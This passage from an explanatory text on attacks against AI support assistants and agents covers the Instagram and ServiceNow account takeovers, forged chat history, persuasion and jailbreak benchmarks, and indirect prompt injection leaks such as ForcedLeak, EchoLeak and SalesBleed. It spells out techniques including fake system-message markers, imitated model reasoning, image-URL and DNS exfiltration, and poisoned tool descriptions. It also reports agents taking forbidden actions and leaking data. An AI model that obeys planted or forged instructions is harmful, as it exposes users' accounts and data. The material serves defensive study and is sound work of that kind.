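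Meta's explanation of where the failure lay is the more convincing one, because a working comparison would have stopped the attack whatever the model wrote. Meta did have a reason to prefer that explanation, since a bug in other code is less embarrassing than a flaw in an AI product it had just extended to every account. Its statement that "the tool itself worked properly" is also true only if "the tool" means the conversational part. The assistant also includes the code that sends the link, and as a whole it gave away accounts.

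### Two-factor authentication and the date of the fix

According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against every account that had it turned on. Their admission is fairly good evidence, because they had an interest in making the method sound powerful.

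Engadget, however, reports that security researchers said the method worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* describes a case reported by Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps. Wong said that someone took over a secondary account with a four-letter username even though two-factor authentication was on, and that the password of Wong's main account changed as well. The password change fits Meta's version of events, since an attacker could have reset the password and then failed to log in. The takeover does not fit unless the thief used another method, which Wong's report doesn't rule out.

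The disagreement also affects the count, because Meta left out everyone who had two-factor authentication. If that protection failed for some of them, 20,225 is no longer an upper bound.

The sources also conflict on when the attack stopped. Meta's letter says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation, which was Sunday, May 31, according to the Maine filing. On Monday its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the issue "has already been fixed". On Tuesday more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, as The Next Web notes, citing TechCrunch. Android Authority relays one channel's claim that Meta had only removed a "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it.

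That claim contradicts Meta's letter, which says that disabling the tool took the vulnerable code path out of production. The people on the channels were selling stolen usernames, so they gained from people believing the method still worked. Some of Tuesday's victims may have been attacked earlier and only noticed that day, and Meta was also sending password-reset notices. None of this proves that the attacks had stopped. If Meta removed only the button on the first day, the claim would describe a common mistake, in which a company closes the chat window but the function behind it still runs for anyone who calls it directly. An address check inside the function that sends the link would cover both the chat window and direct calls.

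The June 5 letter describes the repair of the authentication check as a future condition for relaunching the tool, so "fixed" did not mean that the check had been repaired. By then, Meta had switched the tool off, cancelled the reset links the tool had produced through the flaw, and made affected users prove their identity again and choose new passwords. It also began to review similar recovery processes across its other services. Maine's entry gives June 19 as the date for notifying users and records that Meta did not offer them identity theft protection.

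The letter sets no date for a relaunch. No lawsuit or enforcement action over the takeovers is widely known.

### ServiceNow's agents and the borrowed administrator

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run internal services such as IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, lets employees file a ticket or order a laptop, and they can do so from workplace chat programs like Slack without logging in to ServiceNow. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, found that someone without an account could use this route to act as an administrator. He reported the flaw on October 23, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. MITRE's public record of it, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on January 12 and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

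Outside messages reach ServiceNow's Virtual Agent through a provider, ServiceNow's term for a set of rules for one kind of integration. The provider checks a secret to confirm that the message comes from a genuine integration, then identifies which ServiceNow user sent it. When ServiceNow added AI agents to the product, it added new providers for them, and these did both steps badly.

The secret was the same for every customer, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any organization where these providers were active. The secret alone gave the sender no special rights, because Virtual Agent still treated them as an unknown outsider.

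The provider identified outside senders by email address alone, without a password or second factor. If the address belonged to a ServiceNow account, the provider linked the sender to that account and treated everything that followed as coming from its owner. The sender never went through the organization's own login page, so any protections the organization had added there did not apply. In the terms used above, a linked external identity was no more trustworthy than a fact stated in the chat.

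Customers generally understood that they had to deploy an AI agent to a chat channel before anyone could run it there. Costello found an internal workflow that would run any agent marked as active, deployed or not, if the user had the necessary permissions. ServiceNow also shipped all customers an example agent that could create records in any database table, including those for users and their roles. Someone impersonating an administrator could therefore use the chat to run a privileged agent that the organization had never chosen to offer there.

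As a further safeguard, the tool that created records ran in a supervised mode, so the agent had to ask for approval in the conversation before each change. The agent's replies went to a fixed address that Costello did not control, so he never saw the request, but he could still approve it by waiting a few seconds and sending a message telling the agent to go ahead. The agent created a new user. Costello approved the next step in the same way, and the agent made that user an administrator. The ordinary "forgot password" function then gave him a working login.

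A confirmation step works as a check only if someone other than the attacker answers it. Here the system asked the administrator to confirm in the chat, where Costello was already posing as the administrator. An approval request sent to a registered device would have reached the real administrator.

The authorization checks worked correctly. According to MITRE's record, a user could impersonate another and perform whatever operations that other person "is entitled to perform". Each action was within an administrator's rights. Checking each call against the user's own permissions, which was the remedy for the stranger's order in the lamp shop, would not have helped because the system had misidentified the user.

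ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. It updated the systems it hosts, while customers who run the software on their own machines had to install an update. Costello considers these fixes temporary, since an organization could later build an equally powerful agent or configure a provider with equally weak identity checks. He recommends requiring a second factor when the provider links an account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. He warns that the script that makes the link must also contain the code for this check, so changing the setting alone is not enough. He also advises organizations to review agents before they go live and to switch off those that nobody has used for 90 days.

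AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. No attacker is known to have used the flaw. In MITRE's record, a January 14 entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reports none. The Instagram attack was much simpler, and thousands of people may have lost accounts to it.

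### What changes when software replaces the help desk

The Next Web writes that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an email address. That may be true, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs on Security interviewed about the Instagram attack, pointed out that callers also talk human support employees into giving them access to other people's accounts.

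Staff can also be the attackers. In 2018, according to a summary in Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*, T-Mobile was investigating a store employee who had allegedly made unauthorized changes to a subscriber's account to steal a three-letter Instagram username. The method was a SIM swap, which moves a victim's phone number to the thief's SIM card so that the thief receives the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes. The victim had already taken the precautions that T-Mobile recommended. Nobody deceived the employee, but the prize and the weakness were the same as in many of the Instagram takeovers. The support channel had more authority over the account than the person using it should have had.

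ServiceNow is a closer comparison, because Costello could send the same false identity to a person or to an agent. Before he found the workflow that ran agents, the most he could do was have the chatbot pass a message to a human support worker, such as a request, apparently from the administrator, to set up an account for a contractor. He judged that risk fairly small. The worker might have complied, but might also have found the request odd, replied with a question or called the administrator, and Costello would not have seen any reply. The agent asked for approval too, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation. The identity flaw was the same in both versions, and it became critical because an agent that could write to the database had replaced the worker.

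Automation also lets attackers take over more accounts. The T-Mobile employee allegedly went to considerable trouble for one username. If all 20,225 accounts in Meta's filing were taken over, attackers averaged about 460 a day for over six weeks. A caller who fools one support worker has to start again with the next, who may be more careful, but a method that exploits a check missing from an assistant's code works for everybody who learns it. The people on Telegram could pass it on as a video.

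Account owners are also worse off. Meta had given the automated channel the power to hand over accounts, but users who lost their Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to bring the problem to a human.

Code that compares two email addresses is still safer than a person, who can forget to compare them, accept a good story about why they differ, or take a bribe. The risk comes when software replaces support workers, because some of what they do is not in any written procedure. A worker who hesitates over an odd request is applying a check that nobody specified, and a developer who automates the written procedure leaves that check out without noticing. Once someone notices, software is easier to correct. Meta could cancel every outstanding link from the faulty path on the day it found the problem, whereas a company whose staff have been too trusting has to retrain them one at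 a time.

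## Attacks typed into the chat

A user whose identity has been verified can still lie. Suppose Victor, a real customer of the lamp shop, passes every identity check and wants a refund he isn't owed. His lamp arrived intact fifty days ago, and the system prompt allows refunds only for damage within thirty days. He can type whatever he likes for as long as he likes.

He could try to persuade the assistant that an exception applies. He might write that someone at the shop promised him the refund by phone, and repeat this each time the assistant refuses. Such a message doesn't look technical, and if the story were true, the refund might be the right decision.

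He could instead try to override the shop's instructions, for example with text made to look like a new system prompt that sets the refund window to ninety days.

He could also forge earlier messages so that the assistant seems to have already approved the refund. This works only if the shop's server trusts the chat history that the customer's browser sends.

### Forged conversation history

Each part of a conversation has a label, called a role, that identifies its source to the model. The system role marks the operator's instructions, the user role marks what the customer typed, the assistant role marks the model's earlier replies, and the tool role marks tool results. Model makers train their models to give system messages the most authority and user messages and tool results less. Researchers call this the instruction hierarchy.

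The training helps only if the labels are true. Some chat software stores the conversation in the customer's browser, which sends it back with each new message, and anyone can change what their own browser sends. Victor could edit one of the assistant's replies or insert a system message, and the model would receive his words as if they came from the shop.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, looked for this flaw in 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that let a small business put a commercial language model on its website. They found traces of the plugins on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 archive of the web, and on 17,474 sites by April 2025. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted whatever conversation history the browser sent. Seven of those accepted forged system messages as well as forged assistant messages. None showed the forgeries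 in the dashboard where a site's owner reads conversations.

Fewer than 8,000 sites were actually open to attack, because a trace of a chatbot in an archive does not prove that the site has a working one. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

Researchers also tested the flaw on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt succeeded in 1% of cases. A forged system message raised that to 56%, and a forged assistant message to 55%. In all, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts. Those prompts were mostly harmless variations on a template, but the increase from 1% shows that a false label made the models much more likely to comply.

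Developers can fix this with ordinary web programming. The server can store the history or sign the messages so that it can detect any change. The signature should cover the whole conversation, since an attacker could still drop or reorder individually signed messages. Kaya and colleagues warned the eight developers in October 2024, and the most popular plugin moved its history to the server by December. The second most popular still accepts forged messages because some of its features rely on changing messages, but it now logs a warning.

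An attacker's potential gain depends on the chatbot's tools. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots running on it with active tools. The most common ready-made tools were web search and appointment booking, and 42 chatbots had tools that the sites had built themselves. Leaked descriptions suggest that these custom tools included order lookups, database access and password recovery. The 144 chatbots were not open to the forged-history attack because the plugin had already been patched, but visitors could still try to misuse the tools with ordinary messages.

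The plugins could also pass text written by strangers to the model. Of 100 randomly chosen shops that used the most popular plugin, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from customer reviews, where an attacker could plant instructions. Seven of the 17 plugins inserted text copied from the website under the system role, which gives a reviewer's words the same authority as the shop's own instructions.

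### What a stricter system prompt protects

Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated assistant for a shop that sells water bottles, ran it on 11 models, and attacked it ten times in each setting. In one attack, they tried to extract the system prompt. In another, which they call task hijacking, they tried to make the assistant write a program. Criminals can use task hijacking to resell access to a model that somebody else pays for.

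The third attack, tool hijacking, is closest to the lamp shop's problem. The assistant had a tool that posted a notice to a staff channel in Slack when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker's message claimed to update the instructions for this tool. The attack succeeded if the assistant posted a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads.

The researchers based their three system prompts on prompts they had found on live sites. The loose one told the model to act as a sales agent. The strict one also banned tasks unrelated to that role, and the strictest banned programming by name.

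| Attack | Role of the attacker's message | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | User | 2.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Extracting the system prompt | Assistant (forged) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Task hijacking | User | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task hijacking | Assistant (forged) | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Tool hijacking | User | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Tool hijacking | Assistant (forged) | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

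These are average successes in ten runs. For messages in the user role, the strict prompt ended task hijacking but made no difference to tool hijacking, probably because writing a program is outside a sales agent's job, so a ban on unrelated tasks covers it. Posting a notice is part of the job, and the attacker changes only where it goes and what it contains. In the lamp shop, "only discuss lamps" would stop Victor from getting free programming help, but it wouldn't block a refund, because a refund is about a lamp.

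The average of 3.7 combines very different results. Google's three Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 obeyed the attacker in all ten runs under every prompt, while the other seven models did so in at most two. A stricter prompt could prevent almost nothing in those seven, so the finding about user messages rests on the four models that always failed. The forged assistant messages provide broader evidence. With them, tool hijacking of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 0 runs in ten under the loose prompt to all ten under the strict one. A model told to follow its instructions closely may also follow forged ones closely, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

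The differences between vendors depended on the attack, though Gemini models were the weakest overall. When the attack came in a user message, no Claude model revealed its prompt or wrote the program, and OpenAI's five models almost never misused the tool. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The attacks were also simple, with one fixed wording for each goal.

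Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tool's own instructions to add rules, such as a requirement to use only the preconfigured channel. This cut the success of attacks by 40% to 75%. If the channel never changes, code can fill it in instead of the model, as with the lamp shop's order number.

### Talking a support agent out of its policy

Much of the research on whether support agents follow company policy builds on *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated help desk for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer with a written goal, and the agent must use its tools to help the customer while obeying a policy document. Pai and Xian (2026) note in *FraudBench* that τ-bench scores the final state of the database. Its successor, τ²-bench, has an official scorer that requires an exact match with a target state, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026).

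In the lamp shop, that target might contain one refund of $38 on order 4417 and no other change. An agent that only claims to have made the refund fails, and so does one that makes it but also replaces an email address. This score would miss an agent disclosing a stranger's order, because that leaves the database unchanged. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, also reports that some tasks remain unsolvable even after revisions.

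*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer, which doesn't try to trick the agent, with an attacker called CRAFT. It used 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as canceling an ineligible ticket. CRAFT first reads the policy and works out which facts would change the agent's answer. It then falsely claims facts that would help, such as that the passenger bought insurance, and avoids mentioning those that would hurt, such as that the ticket is a basic economy fare. If the agent refuses, CRAFT repeats the false claim later.

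CRAFT, which uses tailored lies, got an agent running on GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 70% of attempts, and at least once in four attempts on 85% of the tasks. A simulated customer who simply asked succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Emotional appeals succeeded in 50%, an attempt to override the agent's instructions in 47.5%, and a well-known jailbreak in 35%. Each method had 80 runs, so the gap between overriding and asking is only four runs and may be chance. CRAFT's lead over asking is much larger, at 22 runs.

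The agents did better with a simpler rule. In 30 retail tasks, the policy required them to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and CRAFT got past this rule in 2.5% of attempts with GPT-4o and 31.7% with Qwen2.5, the weakest of five models. Nakash and colleagues also tried reminding agents of the relevant policy before every reply. In the airline tasks, the reminders made single attempts less successful, but CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of those tasks when given four attempts.

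CRAFT could read the whole policy, which many customers can't do. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) withheld the policy from the attacker and tested newer models. Its simulated customer had a cover story for each of 17 retail scenarios and a list of tactics to try, such as urgency or a claim that another agent had already approved the request. In one scenario, the customer wanted a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. After running out of tactics, the customer asked for a permitted alternative if there was one, and the agent was supposed to provide it.

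The researchers compared this with an attacker who had the same goal but no script. They also ran a version in which the customer first completed an honest, unrelated task in the same conversation.

| Model | Failures, attacker without a script | Failures, story and tactics | Failures, story and tactics after an honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
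| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

These rates overstate how often the attacker won. An agent failed if it used a forbidden tool or left the database in the wrong state, which also happened if it refused the permitted request at the end. The middle column also comes from only 17 scenarios, which the researchers repeated with different names and order numbers to get about 150 tests per model.

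The effect of the honest task is better supported, since failures rose for all six models and in 13 of the 17 scenarios. Conversation length does not seem to explain it. The two models that the researchers checked failed in 57.2% of conversations with an honest task, compared with 39.9% of conversations of similar length without one. Sending the policy again before the attack did not help. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the first task builds trust. If so, Victor would be more likely to get the refund if he first asked for help with a real order.

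Pai and Xian, of the AI infrastructure company LeanMCP, tested four banking agents on 107 attempted frauds. The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of them safely. Each attack ran only once and a small language model judged the results, so the ranking of the agents means little. The standard was also strict, because an agent could refuse and still fail if it had not recognized the fraud.

Their scenarios expose a weakness in checks that examine one tool call at a time. In one, a customer admits that the money in his account is somebody else's payroll, then asks for an ordinary transfer between accounts with the same owner. Code that compares only the owners would allow the transfer. His earlier admission makes it suspicious, but only the model receives the conversation.

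### A public competition in overriding instructions

The largest body of evidence on overriding an assistant's rules comes from human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The UK AI Security Institute and several model makers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own rules and a forbidden outcome. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden outcome it faced. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in other content.

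One of the most common techniques was to type new rules between markers like those that models use internally to set off a system message. Some attackers replaced the whole system prompt this way, while others only added an exception to one rule. Attackers also imitated the model's private reasoning, as if it had already judged the request acceptable, or announced a new session with different facts about the user. All of these techniques worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the competition, in a scenario where the attacker wanted a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had been told that its user was 14.

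A message typed into the chat reaches the model with the correct user label, unlike a forged history. The attacker relies on the model to judge the message by its appearance rather than by that label.

Attackers could also reuse successful attacks. One template needed only a new request swapped in, and it succeeded with a single message in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The organizers collected 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

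The competition has a successor, but it covers only planted instructions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models by 464 people, who tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated that format through August 2026 and followed it with a public bug bounty on the same problem. These results cannot show whether people have become less successful at attacking through the chat.

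### What the newest models resist

Most of these models are now old, and there is good evidence that stronger ones withstand overriding. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The attacks came from another OpenAI model trained to find weaknesses. TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, reports that Anthropic stopped using the 2025 competition's benchmark because its Claude models had nearly saturated it.

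Both companies tested their own products, though, and a model that resists last year's attacks may still fail on new ones. Attackers can also keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some targets evidently resist repeated attempts, but most failed within 100.

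The reply is weaker for persuasion. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 0.05% failure rate, failed in 36% of the conversations in TACT-Bench. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers automated attacks and the second covers whole conversations with a persistent liar, with failures that include only withholding legitimate help. There is still reason to expect persuasion to outlast overriding. A fake system prompt is an odd thing for a customer to type, and a model can learn to distrust it. But a false claim that somebody approved a refund can have exactly the same wording as a true one, so no model can detect the lie from the words alone. A better model may be more consistent in demanding the proof that a policy requires, and the three leading models did fail less often than the other three.

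The obvious remedy, checking the claim in code, helped only modestly in TACT-Bench. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried fixed checks, written from the policy, that could block a proposed change before it ran. These reduced failures by about 8 percentage points on average. A second language model that reviewed each proposed change against the conversation reduced them by 9 points. Some of the remaining failures were legitimate requests left undone, which blocking cannot fix. The fixed checks also missed violations that were apparent only from the dialogue.

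A company can get some of that evidence from its own records instead of the dialogue. An airline's booking records show whether a passenger bought insurance, so CRAFT's lie would fail if the cancellation function checked them. If the lamp shop's staff record every promised refund on the order, issue_refund can check for that record, and Victor's story about a phone call no longer matters. But no record shows whether a lamp arrived broken, so the shop has to limit how much a false damage claim can cost.

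## Attacks hidden in content the assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content the model reads. This can make an assistant misuse its tools even when the person in the chat is honest. Victor had to argue with the assistant for his refund, but this attack only requires the outsider to leave text somewhere the assistant will read it, such as in a contact form, and a user with more access than the outsider to ask the assistant about it later.

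### From a contact form to a leak

Suppose the lamp shop's staff have their own assistant, which can look up customers and their orders. The shop's website has a wholesale inquiry form that anyone can fill in without an account. An attacker enters a plausible company name and writes a paragraph in the comments box telling the assistant to include other customers' details in its answer.

The website saves the inquiry like any other. The attacker's paragraph may stay in the database for weeks without doing anything. Then Ines, who handles wholesale, asks the assistant to summarize the inquiry. The orchestrator fetches the record and adds it to the model's input, so her request and the attacker's paragraph are part of the same text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it writes a call to the customer database. The orchestrator runs the call with Ines's access and adds the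 results to the model's input.

Checking the call against Ines's permissions would not stop it, because she is logged in, she asked for a summary, and her job entitles her to read customer records. The same check would stop Maya from reading a stranger's order because she has no right to see it, but this attacker is using Ines's access.

The attacker can't see Ines's screen, so he still has to get the data out, and an image is the most convenient way. To display a picture, the chat window requests it from the server named in the picture's address, and that server receives the whole address. If the model writes an image address that ends with a customer's name and phone number, the server's owner gets both as soon as the answer appears. Ines might notice a broken picture. A link can carry the same data, but she has to click on it. If the assistant has a tool for sending email, the model can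 put the data in a message.

### ForcedLeak and EchoLeak

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found this chain in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building AI agents. Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and sales leads. Its Web-to-Lead feature turns submissions from a form on a company's website into such records. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on July 28, 2025. It had a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and affected every organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on.

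ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker put text in a form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, and extracted data through an image.

Salesforce already defended against such images with a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load content and has the browser refuse all others. But one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received whatever the agent sent there. Salesforce regained the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agents' output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. In a statement to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the company described the patches only as limits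 on where output can go. They do not change how the model reads a lead's description. The site also lists measures to protect the model's input, such as checking for injected instructions in every field that outsiders can fill in.

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the user asking about the attacker's text. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. It searches for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could send an employee one email and wait for a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it, possibly along with confidential documents.

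Microsoft's defenses went beyond a list of domains like Salesforce's. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and then the software that removes links from answers. The attack sent the data out in an image address, as ForcedLeak did. According to Zenity, the request passed the content security policy because it went through a trusted Microsoft domain.

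In both cases the browser followed its list correctly, but one listed domain no longer had an owner and the other could be used to pass data on. A list of trusted addresses protects customers only if someone keeps checking every entry for both problems.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim Labs published the vulnerability on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no attacker had used it to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Aim Labs called it the first AI vulnerability that needs no click from the victim, but Zenity points out that its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, demonstrated attacks of this kind on Copilot at a conference in 2024.

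### Closing one exit at a time

After Salesforce restricted where agents' output could go, researchers found other ways to extract data. In April 2026, Salesforce and Microsoft patched two more flaws discovered by Capsule Security, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). The Salesforce attack again began with a public lead form, but this time the agent emailed the lead data out. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a Microsoft SharePoint form could trigger actions connected to Copilot and send customer data to the attacker's email address.

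SalesBleed, another set of weaknesses in Agentforce, followed in September 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a website's numeric address. Whoever owns a domain can see the names that computers look up under it, so data hidden in such a name reaches the owner even if no page or image loads. A rule about which pages may load does not necessarily cover the lookup.

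After researchers at Radware showed that planted text could make ChatGPT attach private data to a web address, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. One of the researchers then found a way to leak data using only addresses that the attacker had prepared in advance. OpenAI blocked this method in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

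Taking the email tool away from the agent that reads outside text may not help if other agents still have it. Aaron Costello, who found the ServiceNow flaw described above, planted an instruction in a ServiceNow support ticket asking for data from somebody else's ticket. The agent that read it recruited other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow considered this intended behavior. The company warned customers but left the feature on by default.

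| Case | Where the attacker leaves the text | How the data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce web form | Image address on an expired domain |
| EchoLeak | Email to an employee | Image address on a trusted Microsoft domain |
| ServiceNow test | Support ticket | Email sent by another agent |
| Agentforce, April 2026 | Public lead form | Email |
| Copilot, April 2026 | SharePoint form | Email |
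| SalesBleed | Web form | DNS lookup |

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three, and that the last is generally the easiest to remove. The cases since ForcedLeak support his first claim more than his second, because each fix closed a known route out, and finding every route in a large product is evidently hard.

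Blocking every channel that could leak data would also not protect the lamp shop from planted instructions that get the assistant to misuse its privileged tools. If a gift message gets the assistant to run change_email and then send_reset_link, the shop's own mail system sends the attacker a link that gives them control of the account. Planted instructions could also trigger a fraudulent refund, which involves no secret data.

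Most of these findings are demonstrations by companies that sell security products, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals succeed. But in August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a new form of Microsoft's earlier problem, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that let an attacker steal emails, private files and login codes if an employee clicked one link. The attack combined an injected prompt with two ordinary web bugs. A thief who can read login codes may be able to take over accounts by getting past two-factor authentication, which protected many Instagram users.

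### Tool descriptions and tool results

An attacker can also plant text in the tool descriptions that the model receives. If the lamp shop builds all its tools, its own developers write these descriptions, but many companies install ready-made tools from public directories. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory, mcp.so, had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch. Anyone who publishes a tool there can write text that goes straight into the model's input at each company that installs it.

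In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used tool descriptions to steal conversations. A tool's code normally cannot read the chat and receives only the arguments in the call, so the attacker needs the model to choose the tool and copy the conversation into those arguments. The descriptions in the study presented the extra information as necessary for a correct result, rather than openly ordering the model to copy it. For example, the description of an address checker might say that the tool needs the customer's earlier messages.

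The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, to find effective descriptions. A language model proposed tool names and descriptions, and the researchers tested them on an agent with simulated users, each with their own request, history and list of tools. A proposal earned a higher reward if the agent chose the tool and passed it arguments that closely matched the user's private context. The resulting descriptions also worked on agents that used a different model from the one in training. Existing detectors were not enough to stop them, since many look for suspicious commands and these descriptions don't need any.

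Hu and colleagues studied harmful code inside tools. In the systems they describe, an installed tool inherits the agent's access to files, which may include stored passwords and keys. They had coding models write 1,300 tools with 13 kinds of harmful behavior, such as stealing credentials or deleting database records. With four commercial models, each working tool cost one to four cents on average. They also hid the same behaviors in 5,727 real tools. Scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

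This second attack is closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection, since the model only has to choose the tool and the tool's code carries out the attack. An organization can avoid both attacks by writing its own tools or reviewing the code and descriptions of those it installs.

Even a tool that isn't malicious can return hostile text, because its results may contain whatever someone put in the source. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an example from Check Point Research. ChatGPT runs code in isolated workspaces that cannot contact each other, but workspaces from different accounts could reach the same internal service for installing software and leave notes there that any other workspace could read. An attacker left instructions in the notes and used a prompt or shared conversation to make the victim's agent check them. In the demonstration,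 the agent fetched the victim's Gmail data and left it for the attacker while answering the victim's question as usual.

The stolen data in that attack traveled through OpenAI's own service, so a list of trusted outside addresses would not have helped. OpenAI has since closed the route.

Planted text can also outlast the conversation if the assistant has a memory. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker adding an invented policy rule to the long-term memory of OpenClaw, an agent that people operate through messaging apps. The agent then refuses a harmless request in a later session. This is a single case study without a measured success rate, but a support assistant that saves notes about customers could have the same problem. Deleting the form that contained the planted text would not delete a note the assistant had already made from it.

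### Why a model treats data as instructions

The orchestrator can correctly label the request as written by Ines and the inquiry as coming from a form, but the model still processes them together. Alpay and Alpay use attention, the step in which a model combines information from different parts of its input, to explain why labels cannot guarantee that the two stay separate.

For each piece of text, the model computes a score s for how relevant each available piece is, then converts the scores into weights:

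weight of piece i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all available pieces j)

Since e raised to any finite power is positive, a planted sentence can receive a very small weight but never exactly zero. Marks placed around the form to make the model treat everything between them as data are also just text. They can change the scores, often usefully, but nothing in the formula makes them a barrier.

Removing all influence would also make the assistant useless, because it cannot summarize an inquiry without reading it. The shop wants the text to affect the summary without affecting which customer records the assistant opens. Alpay and Alpay define this goal by comparing two runs with the same request and the same operator's rules. In one run the document contains a planted instruction, and in the other it doesn't, though both contain the same information that the assistant may legitimately use.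 The system meets the goal if

|P(forbidden result with planted text) − P(forbidden result without it)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. For Ines's assistant, a forbidden result could be any search for a customer unrelated to the inquiry. Subtracting the second probability removes mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

Under this definition, someone must still decide which influence is legitimate, and that is hard with a customer form. "Please send the invoice to our accountant" is an instruction from an outsider, but a good assistant may be supposed to follow it. A model that ignored every request in a form would fail at much of customer support. Whether it should follow this one depends on who the customer is and what the shop has allowed, and the model can't determine either from the wording alone.

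### Training and classifiers

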